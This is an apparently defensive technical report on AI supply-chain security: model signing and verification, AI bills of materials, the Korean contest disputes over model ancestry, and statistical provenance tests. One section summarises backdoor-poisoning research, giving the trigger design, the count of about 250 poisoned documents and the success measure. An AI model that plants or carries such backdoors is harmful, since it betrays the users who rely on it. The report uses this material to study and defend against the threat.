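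The result depends on where and when the check runs. A check on the victim's computer would have passed, as would one in the bucket during the first 1.4 seconds. The check had to run in Google's serving infrastructure, on the copy the server was about to load, before the server opened the file. The server also needed to get the expected identity from the customer's settings, because the attacker controlled everything in the bucket and could have added their own signature.

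The customer could have got the same protection by recording a plain hash of the model before uploading it and checking the file against that hash at loading. The same organisation uploaded and used the model, so it already knew which file to expect. Signatures are more useful for models from other developers, because a user can't know the hash of a developer's next release in advance. Neither method would have kept the model confidential, since the attacker's program downloaded the original before replacing it.

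Kliukovkin has proposed a load-time check of this kind for KServe, a widely used platform for serving models on Kubernetes. The program that downloads the model would compare the model's hash with an expected value, verify its signature, or do both. In Kliukovkin's measurements, hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. Under this design, another program with access to the same files could still change them after the check.

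### A poisoned model can have a valid signature

Google claims in its announcement of version 1.0 that users can trust a signed model as long as nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. This is too strong, because an attacker can corrupt a model through its training data without touching the infrastructure. Red Hat lists dataset poisoning among the attacks that signing helps to prevent, but signing helps only when somebody alters a dataset after its owner has signed it.

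In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how little bad data an attacker would need to poison a model. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio. They trained the other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, on either half or double that ratio.

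The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise. They measured the perplexity of the model's output, or how unpredictable the text was, with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

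The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to poison.

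The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. The team trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results don't show that an attacker could plant a dangerous backdoor in a finished commercial product. A model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and Anthropic stresses that the backdoors were simple and the behaviour low-stakes. The team did not test whether backdoors from initial training would survive the usual safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

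The study still shows the limit of signing. A developer who unknowingly trains on 250 poisoned documents will sign the model in good faith, and every user's signature check will succeed. Once somebody discovers the backdoor, signatures let users confirm whether they have the affected files. If the developer also made build attestations that include dataset hashes, it could find other models trained on the same data.

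### Withdrawing a signed version

A signature also remains valid after a model is out of date. Suppose the flaw that exposed customers' addresses in version 5 of the shop's assistant was in its weights, alder-orders-1. An intruder could replace the alder-orders-2 files with those older files and their original signature. Both checks would succeed, because the shop signed alder-orders-1 and nobody has altered it since.

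Software can prevent this with revocation, which withdraws trust from something already signed, or with a freshness check, which confirms that a version is the current one. Maruseac and colleagues describe neither in their introduction to the OMS format, and the tool's documentation describes verification only as checking the signature and comparing the hashes. The format has an optional section for extra information, which could eventually hold a version number, but in June 2025 support for it was still only planned. Operators should assume they have to provide both protections themselves.

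Revoking the signer's certificate is usually too broad a response because it would withdraw trust from every model signed with that certificate, including the corrected one. Sigstore's certificates expire almost immediately, but its signatures are designed to remain verifiable afterward. An operator could use the log's record of signing times to help reject very old releases, though a model's age is a poor guide to whether it is vulnerable.

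A developer could instead publish a signed list of withdrawn versions, which users' software would check before loading a model. An intruder might block the list or supply an old copy, so each edition would need to expire soon after publication, and the software would have to refuse to load any model without a current list. But if the list stayed offline until users' copies expired, models that had not been withdrawn would stop loading too.

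Most operators would do better to keep their own list of approved versions, identified by the hashes of their manifests, and remove each version when they retire it. The server would then reject alder-orders-1 despite its valid signature. Kliukovkin's proposal allows for this by supporting pinned hashes alongside signatures. A pinned hash lets the server reject an outdated version, and a signature helps the operator decide whether to approve a new one. Operators still have to learn that a version is unsafe, so developers need a reliable way to notify the people who use their models.

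## The G7 list for an AI bill of materials

An operator who learns that a model is unsafe has to find every system that uses it. An AI bill of materials should make that search quick. It is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and services in an AI system. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, its recommendations on what the list should contain.

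### What an ordinary software list leaves out

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program, such as open-source libraries, and the components inside those. When somebody finds a flaw in a library, an organisation can search its lists instead of inspecting every program. If the lists are complete, a search that finds nothing means the flaw doesn't affect the organisation.

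The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies published the current guide to these lists, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, on 29 July 2026. The guide replaces a US government document from 2021 and adds fields such as a hash and a licence for each component.

The guide covers AI software, but a list that follows it can still omit a model. Authors may leave out files that aren't code, including a model's weights, which are numbers. The guide also defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate. A fine-tuned model usually runs without its parent, so the list can omit the parent. CISA and its partners acknowledge that AI systems may need extra fields, but they add none and refer readers to the G7 list. The G7 elements supplement the general ones, so an AI system needs both.

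### The seven clusters

The working group sorted its elements, or fields, into seven clusters. There are 50 elements in total.

| Cluster | Elements | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, including its components, version and data flows |
| Models | 13 | Each model in the system |
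| Dataset properties | 10 | The data used during a model's life, including its origin, hash and sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, compliance, policy and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating measures such as uptime |

The G7 list has no element specifically for a system prompt. If the hypothetical shop followed it, the change to its refund limit might appear only as a new system version and date. The shop would still need its own version record to see what had changed.

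The models cluster is the most useful one for tracing a flaw. The next table fills in its 13 elements for the shop's model.

| Element | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Name | alder-orders-2 |
| Identifier | Git commit 7be1… |
| Version | 2 |
| Timestamp | 28 April |
| Producer | Alder Labs (base model), the shop (fine-tuning) |
| Description | Answers questions about orders; weak in languages other than English; fine-tuned from Alder-30B, release of 3 February |
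| Hash value | 9f3c… |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 |
| Properties | Transformer with 30 billion parameters |
| Input-output properties | Text in, text out |
| Training properties | Fine-tuning on past customer conversations |
| Licence | Open weights, commercial use allowed |
| External references | Link to the model card |

The list puts a model's lineage in the description, along with its capabilities and limitations, rather than in a separate element, so software may struggle to find it. A producer could also record lineage in the metadata cluster, under an element for dependency relationships that covers a component "largely derived" from another. Suppliers could use different places, so a search for a parent model should cover both.

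The working group tells authors to write "unknown" if they don't have a model's version or hash, but gives no such instruction for lineage. CISA's guide has a better rule, which requires authors to state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. Extending that rule to the AI elements would be an easy improvement.

### Searching 40 applications for one base model

Suppose an insurer runs 40 applications, each with an AI bill of materials, and researchers discover a backdoor in the 3 February release of Alder-30B. The insurer searches these bills of materials one field at a time.

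| Field | What the search finds | Affected applications so far |
|---|---|---|
| Name and identifier | Six applications list Alder-30B | Up to 6 |
| Version | Two of the six use a later release without the backdoor | 4 |
| Hash | Another application uses the flawed file under the name "claims-base" | 5 |
| Lineage | Three more use models fine-tuned from the flawed release | 8 |

The system components element connects each model to an application, and the producer element tells the insurer whom to contact.

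The insurer has missed a ninth application, a letter-sorting program that runs letter-sorter-4. A supplier fine-tuned this model from the flawed release and then quantised it, which changed the weights and therefore the hash. The supplier also renamed the model and left out its lineage. As a result, all four searches miss it, and the insurer could declare the problem solved while still running a model with the backdoor.

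An entry of "unknown" would have helped, because the insurer could have searched for that word and questioned the suppliers who used it. A blank field could mean either that the model has an undeclared parent or that it was trained from scratch. Researchers can sometimes detect an undeclared parent by testing the model, but that takes much more work than reading a field.

Lineage also has to go back far enough. If the supplier had started from another company's derivative of Alder-30B and named only that derivative, the insurer would also need the derivative's list.

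Unsafe models do spread this way. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's Insights database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of them in the code of at least one open-source project. They also found 419 fine-tuned derivatives by following the tags in which developers name a base model. The true number of derivatives is probably higher, since this method misses those without a tag.

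A derivative does not always inherit the flaw. One flagged sentiment classifier had 24 derivatives, and only some kept the unsafe file format that had caused the warning. The insurer should therefore test whether each of the three derivatives it found has the flaw.

### How CycloneDX and SPDX record a model

The G7 working group doesn't prescribe a file format. Most organisations that exchange software lists use CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, or SPDX, from the Linux Foundation.

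In CycloneDX, a model is listed as a component alongside ordinary software libraries. Its entry has a name, type, version and package URL, a standard identifier that software can look up. The entry can also hold licences, links and model-card information such as training datasets and known limitations. SPDX describes models and datasets as packages and records the relationships between them.

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a paper for the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) write that both formats can express lineage. Allan Friedman previously led the US government's work on software bills of materials. The supplier of letter-sorter-4 could therefore have named the parent in either format. Friedman and Leiserson argue that the main gap is the lack of agreement on which fields everyone should fill in.

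### Whether anyone can fill in the fields

Most developers on Hugging Face don't record lineage in a form that software can use. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable base-model information for only 25.8%. Few of the others can be original models, because the paper counts 99.6% of the models there as fine-tuned. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% lacked the information.

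Some of the information that does exist is wrong, because users copy it from other repositories or edit it incorrectly. Lan and colleagues wanted to save storage by keeping only the differences between similar models. They found declared lineage so unreliable that they built a system to compare the models' weights instead.

A developer may name the parent model in the text of a model card but not in the proper field. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested how often a simple program could recover the parent from that text, using 2,055 derived models whose parents were already known. The program collected the model names in each card and found the correct parent for 54.3% of the models, nearly always as the first name mentioned. Tools that generate AI bills of materials could fill some gaps this way, though they would probably do worse on models whose parents nobody has recorded.

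People who try to trace models by hand have the same trouble. In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40.0% of model producers and 45.3% of users named undocumented base models as an obstacle. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) points out that merging, which combines the weights of several models into one, makes tracing even harder. Because a merged model has several parents, a lineage field needs room for more than one.

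The largest test of automatically generated lists is by Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool scores each list out of 100 for completeness, and the average was 54.31. Some of the results were:

| Information | Share of lists that include it |
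|---|---|
| Name, version and package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

Nearly every list had something in the description field, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text. Under the G7 list, lineage also goes in the description.

Seven of the model-card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in every list. Model cards often cover those subjects, so the tool probably failed to extract some of the information. Erfan and colleagues report no results for lineage or file hashes, and a list could score well without helping the insurer find a renamed copy or a derivative.

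Developers can produce better lists than outsiders because they have the training records. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that reads those records and uses a language model to write an SPDX list. In a preliminary test on eight open-source projects, the researchers rated 59% of 124 fields as perfect and 32% as good, with minor omissions, while the other 9% had substantial gaps or errors. The results are encouraging, but the projects were small.

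Mistakes are also common in ordinary software bills of materials (SBOMs). *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested SBOM tools on Python software and found that one of the better tools gave the correct package version only 66.6% of the time. Buyers therefore can't assume that a tool-generated list is accurate.

### Matching a list to an advisory

For ordinary software, the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) programme gives each publicly known flaw a number. Security advisories use that number and name the affected products, so an organisation can automatically check its lists for those products.

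Flaws in model weights generally don't get CVE numbers. NVIDIA argues that assigning a number to an individual model is usually the wrong approach, because the vulnerabilities are in the software that loads and uses the weights. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, its AI working group holds a similar view. The group has drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should get numbers, covering problems such as unsafe model loading and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model reads).

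NVIDIA's argument makes sense for unsafe loading, since one repair to the loading software protects people who use many different models. It makes less sense for a backdoor in the weights, which would remain after the insurer updated all its software. The insurer and everyone else with a copy would have to replace or retrain the model. The argument is about most cases, and a backdoor looks like a good reason for an exception.

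*FLARE-AI* (2026) puts the number of CVEs related to machine learning at two. That figure can be right only if it excludes ordinary bugs in machine-learning software, which do get CVE numbers.

Other databases fill only part of the gap. The AI Vulnerability Database assigns its own identifiers, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerability entries in it, all from 2022 and 2023. Protect AI's Insights database is far larger, but it flags individual Hugging Face models, mostly from automated scans. A derivative that no scanner has flagged wouldn't appear there, even if its parent did.

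The insurer can still use its lists without a CVE number. An advisory could identify Alder-30B by name, version and hash, and an employee could search the lists for those details. But somebody would have to notice the advisory and start the search, which is slow and easy to forget when new flaws appear every week.

CVE numbers alone would not solve the problem of derivatives either. *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes a rival format, notes that CycloneDX can attach a CVE to a component and SPDX can link to one, but that neither format connects the CVE to the models that depend on that component. The insurer's software would have to trace the lineage itself.

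### Objections to the G7 list

The most common complaint is that the list is voluntary. The working group states that its elements "are not mandatory", and Friedman said in CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’* that "These aren't the minimum elements", describing them as types of data that could be useful. But Dmitry Raidman, co-founder of the security company Cybeats, said in the same article that the guidance covered 80 to 90% of what was needed and provided a baseline where there had been none.

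A voluntary list can become binding if buyers write it into contracts. Friedman and Leiserson propose working on demand and supply together. On the demand side, governments and companies would require suppliers to know what is in their AI products and to assess new flaws promptly, even if the suppliers didn't share the list. The payment card industry's security standard already requires an inventory of software components, and the European standard EN 304 223 includes inventory requirements for AI.

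On the supply side, developers, buyers and security specialists would agree on a shorter set of fields. Friedman and Leiserson's draft includes a separate field for lineage. They expect many large commercial developers to refuse to fill it in, because these companies treat lineage as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson want the list to record each refusal explicitly.

They think either approach could work alone, but each would carry risks. A standard that no buyer demands could have little practical effect. If the law required lists without agreed fields, suppliers would end up producing a different one for each customer. Their sample legislation gives officials 540 days to settle the fields and another 180 days to start requiring the lists in government contracts.

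Contracts look like the faster route for operators. With a contractual right to ask whether any product contained a derivative of Alder-30B, the insurer might have found the letter sorter even though the supplier wouldn't publish the parent model's name. But, as Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge, the buyer has to trust the supplier's answer.

Another objection is that parts of the list are too vague. Friedman told Infosecurity Magazine that many clusters are "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organisations (*Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*). His paper with Leiserson gives "security controls" and "model input-output properties" as examples. Daniel Bardenstein, who runs the security company Manifest Cyber, told CyberScoop that he was concerned about how easily organisations could implement the guidance.

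These criticisms are fair, but they apply less to the fields the insurer needed. Names, versions and hashes are fairly well defined, and lineage is usually clear to the developer who did the fine-tuning. Organisations should fill in those fields first, even if they complete less of the list, because lineage helps the insurer more than uptime does.

The working group says a list alone is "not sufficient" and needs to be connected to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Raidman adds that the guidance doesn't adequately cover what happens while a system is running. An AI assistant may fetch documents, call outside services or start other agents that exist for only a few minutes, and a list written at release can't include all of them. Operators also need logs of that activity.

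## Testing undeclared ancestry in the Korean national model contest

If a developer leaves a model's parent off its bill of materials, or names the wrong one, other people have to look for the parent by examining the model. Two disputes in South Korea in January 2026 showed how easy it is to misread the evidence. The rules of a government contest to build national AI models required teams to train from scratch, without using weights that somebody else had trained. Critics accused two of the five teams of breaking this rule. They were almost certainly wrong about Upstage and right about Naver Cloud.

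### The claim against Upstage

On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which help keep the values passing through a model in a stable range. According to KoreaTechDesk, he found a cosine similarity of 96.8%. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and 100% means one is a scaled copy of the other.

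Unrelated models can easily produce this figure, even though it looks damning. Developers usually set LayerNorm's scaling parameters to 1 before training starts. If two unrelated lists of numbers both average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, their cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 96%, because the numbers in both lists are mostly close to 1. Their Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average before comparing them, would be close to zero.

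Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied the next day at a livestreamed briefing for about 70 industry and government officials. Digital Today reports that he called the similarity a statistical illusion, which seems right. Some of his other arguments were weaker. He said that the LayerNorm parameters made up only about 0.0004% of the model, and that the other 99.9996% was therefore completely different. That doesn't follow, because Ko had not compared the rest.

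Kim also pointed out that the two models' tokenizers shared only about 80,000 entries. That is 41% of Solar Open's 196,000, whereas he said tokenizers from the same family usually share over 70%. But it is also more than half of GLM's roughly 150,000, so the percentage depends on which tokenizer's total is used. A developer can also replace a tokenizer and keep most of the other weights.

Upstage's best evidence was its training logs and checkpoints, which Kim showed at the briefing. The first checkpoints of a model trained from scratch are nearly random, and later ones improve gradually. A model that started from GLM's weights would work well from the beginning. A dishonest team could invent a log fairly easily, but faking a consistent series of checkpoints would be much harder.

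In a statement on 3 January, quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko said he had gone public before doing further checks and apologised to anyone taken aback by the suddenness of his claims. Ten outside experts then reviewed all five teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Upstage advanced to the second round.

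### Naver Cloud's borrowed encoder

By 6 January the critics had moved on to Naver Cloud. Its model, HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, included a vision encoder, a component that turns images into numbers a language model can use. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* reported claims that the encoder's weights closely matched those of a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by both cosine similarity and Pearson correlation. The Pearson result made this better evidence than Ko's, because a shared average cannot produce a high Pearson correlation. Naver then acknowledged using Qwen's encoder, according to Digital Today.

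The Ministry of Science and ICT eliminated Naver on 15 January for lack of originality, although Venture Square reports that Naver's performance scores were high enough to pass. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team could build on an open model only if it completely reset the weights and retrained them on data it had obtained itself. Naver had used the encoder weights unchanged.

The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) adds that Naver had mentioned the encoders in its technical report and that their licences caused no problem. Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part was minor. The ministry did not count this explanation because Naver gave it after the evaluation had begun. The ministry promised more detailed guidelines on what "from scratch" means, possibly with graded scores, which suggests that the original rule could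 have been clearer.

The two disputes turned on different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm cosine similarity (Upstage) | The models have similar components | Whether one model's weights came from the other |
| Tokenizer overlap (Upstage) | How much vocabulary the models share | Whether the other weights were copied |
| Training logs and checkpoints (Upstage) | The model grew from an untrained state | Whether the records are genuine and complete |
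| Cosine and Pearson similarity of encoder weights (Naver) | The encoders very probably share weights | Whether the rest of the model is original, or whether the rules allow the copying |

### Comparing weights without the common pattern

Ko's mistake was to measure something that unrelated models have in common. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a method that subtracts a common pattern before comparing two models, but it was published in August, seven months too late for the contest's first round.

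Their method works on models made of residual blocks, which include most language models. Each block calculates a correction and adds it to the block's input. The comparison has four steps:

1. For each block, multiply the weight matrices that take data into and out of the correction. The result is a square matrix, M, with d rows and d columns, where d is the width of the model.
2. Subtract the common pattern, which lies along the matrix's diagonal: R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I. Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, and I is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
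3. Scale each R to the same length, pair up the blocks of the two models, and calculate the cosine similarity of each pair.
4. Average the results to get a lineage score, which is close to 1 for near relatives and close to 0 for unrelated models.

The subtraction is essential. When Thakur and Khoury tried to identify related models from the diagonal pattern alone, a related pair outscored an unrelated pair only 41.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

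With the pattern removed, every related pair outscored every unrelated pair on two small benchmarks, one with 52 pairs of simple networks and the other with 45 pairs of GPT-2-style language models of about 30 million parameters each. On the language models, quantised copies scored at least 0.999 and fine-tuned copies 0.980. The lowest score for a related model was 0.855, after the researchers deleted 70% of its weights. Independent models scored at most 0.004, as did distilled models, which start from fresh weights and learn to imitate another model's outputs.

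The researchers also compared Meta's LLaMA-2 7B with ten public models of the same shape. Two known derivatives, Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B, scored above 0.99. CodeLlama-7B, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. None of the seven independent models scored above 0.0004.

A thief could try to disguise a stolen model by reordering its neurons, which changes the stored numbers but not the model's behaviour. When Thakur and Khoury reordered the neurons in public derivatives from four model families, plain cosine similarity between the weights lost more than 93% of its signal. Their own score barely changed, because the reordering cancels out when the matrices are multiplied.

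However, a high score is hard to turn into formal proof. The method counts two models as related if their score is higher than every score from a comparison with a known independent model. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models were unrelated. With n independent models, the method can only guarantee a p-value of 1/(n + 1). The seven in the LLaMA-2 comparison give 1/8, or 12.5%. Reaching the conventional 5% would take 19 independent models of the same shape, and few shapes have that many. CodeLlama's score is still convincing, since it is over 800 times higher than that of any unrelated model.

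The method has other limits that would have mattered in Korea. It only works on models with the same width and number of layers, so it might not have been able to compare Solar Open with GLM. The score doesn't show which model came first. A determined developer can also remove the signature with further training. In a test on small networks, lowering the score to the threshold reduced the model's performance by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

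*Who Built This Model?* (August 2026) reports that existing similarity measures can fail to show even whether two models share an origin. It proposes a fingerprint based on singular values, which describe how strongly a weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, a simpler comparison of singular values failed completely after they rescaled the weights, so any fingerprint of this kind needs testing on models whose weights have been deliberately altered to hide their origin.

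### Comparing outputs

Outsiders often can't get a model's weights. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example suspects that letter-sorter-4 derives from the backdoored Alder-30B, but the supplier offers letter-sorter-4 only as an online service. The insurer could use the test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025), which needs only answers to prompts.

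The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and the alleged parent, and counts how often both produce the same next token. The tester avoids prompts with predictable continuations, such as "To be or not to", because most models would complete them the same way. The tester also measures how often the suspect matches control models, which are similar in purpose to the alleged parent but not ancestors of the suspect. The suspect counts as a derivative only if it matches the alleged parent significantly more often than it matches any control.

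Say the insurer sends 1,000 prompts. Letter-sorter-4 agrees with Alder-30B on 43% of them and with the closest of ten controls on 38%. The average rate is 40.5%, so if the two rates are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.405 × 0.595/1,000), or about 0.022. Dividing the 0.05 difference by the standard error gives the z-score, from which the insurer can look up the p-value:

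| Prompts | Standard error | z | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 2.3 | 0.011 |
| 4,000 | 0.011 | 4.6 | 0.000003 |

Ten controls mean ten comparisons, and each could produce a low p-value by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual limit of 0.05 by ten. The insurer's p-value of 0.011 at 1,000 prompts would normally count as significant, but it misses the new limit of 0.005. The same agreement rates at 4,000 prompts give a p-value well below that limit.

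Nikolić and colleagues use a less strict correction, the Holm-Bonferroni method. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/10, 0.05/9 and so on, up to 0.05 for the last. The closest control always has the largest p-value, so it only has to meet 0.05. If letter-sorter-4 agrees with each of the other nine controls 35% of the time or less, all ten comparisons pass and 1,000 prompts are enough. If it agrees with each of the ten 38% of the time, the smallest p-value is 0.011, which is above 0.005, so the test fails at the first step.

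The insurer and the supplier could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same 1,000 answers. They should agree beforehand on the correction, the controls and the number of prompts. They should also use a calculation for paired data, because every model answers the same prompts, so the samples are not independent.

Nikolić and colleagues tried their test on two collections of Hugging Face models. One had 100 derived models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the other had 383 with under 1 billion. With 3,000 prompts, the test found the parents of 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct. When the researchers suspected a particular parent beforehand, as Ko did, nearly all positive results were correct. These rates may not hold for a company checking a collection in which few models are related, because false alarms would make up a larger share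 of the positives. They also may not hold for models as large as Solar Open.

The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, the share of correct positives fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which had many specialised models. A medical model will agree more with another medical model than with a general one, so the controls have to include models of the same kind.

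Collecting more answers doesn't solve this problem. In Nikolić and colleagues' results, extra prompts revealed more true parents but also produced more false ones, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to ancestry. The insurer's tiny p-value at 4,000 prompts would make it nearly certain that letter-sorter-4 resembles Alder-30B more than it resembles the controls, but it would not show that ancestry is the reason.

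*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this from Pythia, a family of open research models. Pythia-1.4b and pythia-1.4b-deduped were trained separately on two versions of the same dataset, one with duplicate documents removed. The two models agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while pythia-1.4b and one of its own fine-tuned derivatives agreed on 77.1%. The closest of the ten controls reached 64.5%. Nikolić's calculation gave a p-value of about 0.00001, wrongly indicating that one Pythia model came from the other.

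The comparison was a little unfair to Nikolić and colleagues, because Kuditipudi and colleagues took their prompts from text that the models had probably seen in training, and none of the controls was a Pythia model. But a real accuser could easily make the same choices. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that the suspect's developer didn't know about the test. A developer who did know could alter some of the model's answers to hide the resemblance.

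### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues designed a test for whether one model derives from another, and shared training data does not cause a false match. The test uses the order of the original model's training examples. Language models memorize recent examples slightly better than older ones, and models derived from them keep traces of this pattern. The researchers call the effect palimpsestic, after parchments on which earlier writing shows through.

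The developer of the alleged parent model takes a random sample of that model's training texts and notes when each was used in training. It then measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each text. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the developer adjusts these values using an independent reference model. It then calculates the rank correlation between the adjusted values and the training order, which measures how consistently texts used later in training rank as more probable.

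Developers normally shuffle their training data. An unrelated model's training is independent of that shuffle, even if it used exactly the same texts, so its expected correlation is zero. The p-value is therefore exact and doesn't depend on well-chosen controls. The correlations are small, between about 0.001 and 0.1 for unmodified models, but they are clear in a large enough sample.

The researchers tested 29 fine-tuned versions of Pythia models and 12 of OLMo, another open family. The p-value was at most 1 in 100 million for 25 of the Pythia versions and below 1 in 10,000 for all 12 OLMo versions. Six unrelated models gave no significant results. The test also correctly identified pythia-1.4b and its deduped counterpart as independent.

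The four Pythia versions with weaker results were all in the smallest size group tested, about 1.4 billion parameters. Three of them had become much worse at predicting the kind of text the original model was trained on. Fine-tuning can therefore hide a model's origin from this test, though in these cases it also damaged the model.

The main drawback is that the tester needs the parent model's training data in the order it was used. Ko could not have used the test against Upstage, but Zhipu could have, and Alder Labs could run it for the insurer. Many developers keep their training data secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that such a developer could disclose the order of only part of its data, such as its Wikipedia articles, so that others could check the result.

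The test works best when the suspect's service reveals the probability of each token, but many services return only text. The researchers simulated a text-only service by asking an OLMo model for one continuation of each of 3 million text openings, and still got a p-value of 0.00016. They estimated that testing a service would cost about $180 at the May 2025 price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

They also tried to identify a model from text it had already written, without prompting it. One version needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another worked with as few as 320 tokens from very small models, but the tester had to retrain copies of the parent on reshuffled data. Neither seems practical yet for tracing an ordinary document.

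### Whether a hosted service runs the model it names

A customer who pays for a particular model needs to know more than its ancestry. A cheaper, quantised copy of Alder-30B would pass an ancestry test because it does derive from Alder-30B. The customer has to look for the opposite sign, which is that the supplied model agrees with the genuine one less than two unaltered copies would agree with each other.

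For a model with published weights, an auditor can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the service's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) and found that 11 of 31 services differed from the published weights. Those results are now old. A difference also does not prove fraud, because the provider may have quantised the model, used other settings, made a software error or announced an update that the customer missed.

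The size of the difference determines whether an audit can find it. Suppose that two honest copies of a model agree on 97% of prompts, and that a dishonest provider sends a tenth of its requests to a substitute:

| Substitute | Substitute's agreement with the genuine model | Service's overall agreement | z at 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker model | 60% | 93.3% | 3.9 |
| Quantised copy | 92% | 96.5% | 0.6 |

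An audit with 1,000 prompts would almost certainly catch the weaker model but would usually miss the quantised copy. The auditor would need about 7,000 prompts for a 50% chance of catching the copy at the 5% significance level. This helps explain why the output checks described earlier, including API-TAIL, can miss partial or quantised substitutes.

A passed audit is reassuring only if the auditor states how large a substitution the audit could have detected. Providers might recognise an audit and send its requests to the genuine model, so the prompts should look like ordinary traffic and arrive over several weeks.

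An outside auditor has no trusted copy of a model whose weights are secret. Customers can compare a reseller's service with the developer's own, but they have to trust the developer about what its own service runs. The developer could check a reseller with the training-order test, but this would only show whether the reseller's model descends from the developer's.

A publisher can also mislabel a model by mistake. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use to study training, and found no link to the deduplicated data it was supposedly trained on. Its answers instead matched the training order of the original dataset, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. The publisher had probably uploaded the wrong model under that name, and studies that relied on the label may have drawn wrong conclusions about the effect of removing duplicates.

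### Which weaknesses a derivative inherits

Nikolić and colleagues propose using their test to trace a flawed base model's derivatives, among other uses, but they didn't check whether derivatives inherit their parents' flaws. The evidence from other studies is mixed and depends on the kind of flaw.

A component copied without changes keeps all its weaknesses. If somebody found images that Qwen's encoder misreads, the encoder in Naver's model should misread them similarly. The language model behind the encoder might react differently, but Naver would have to check.

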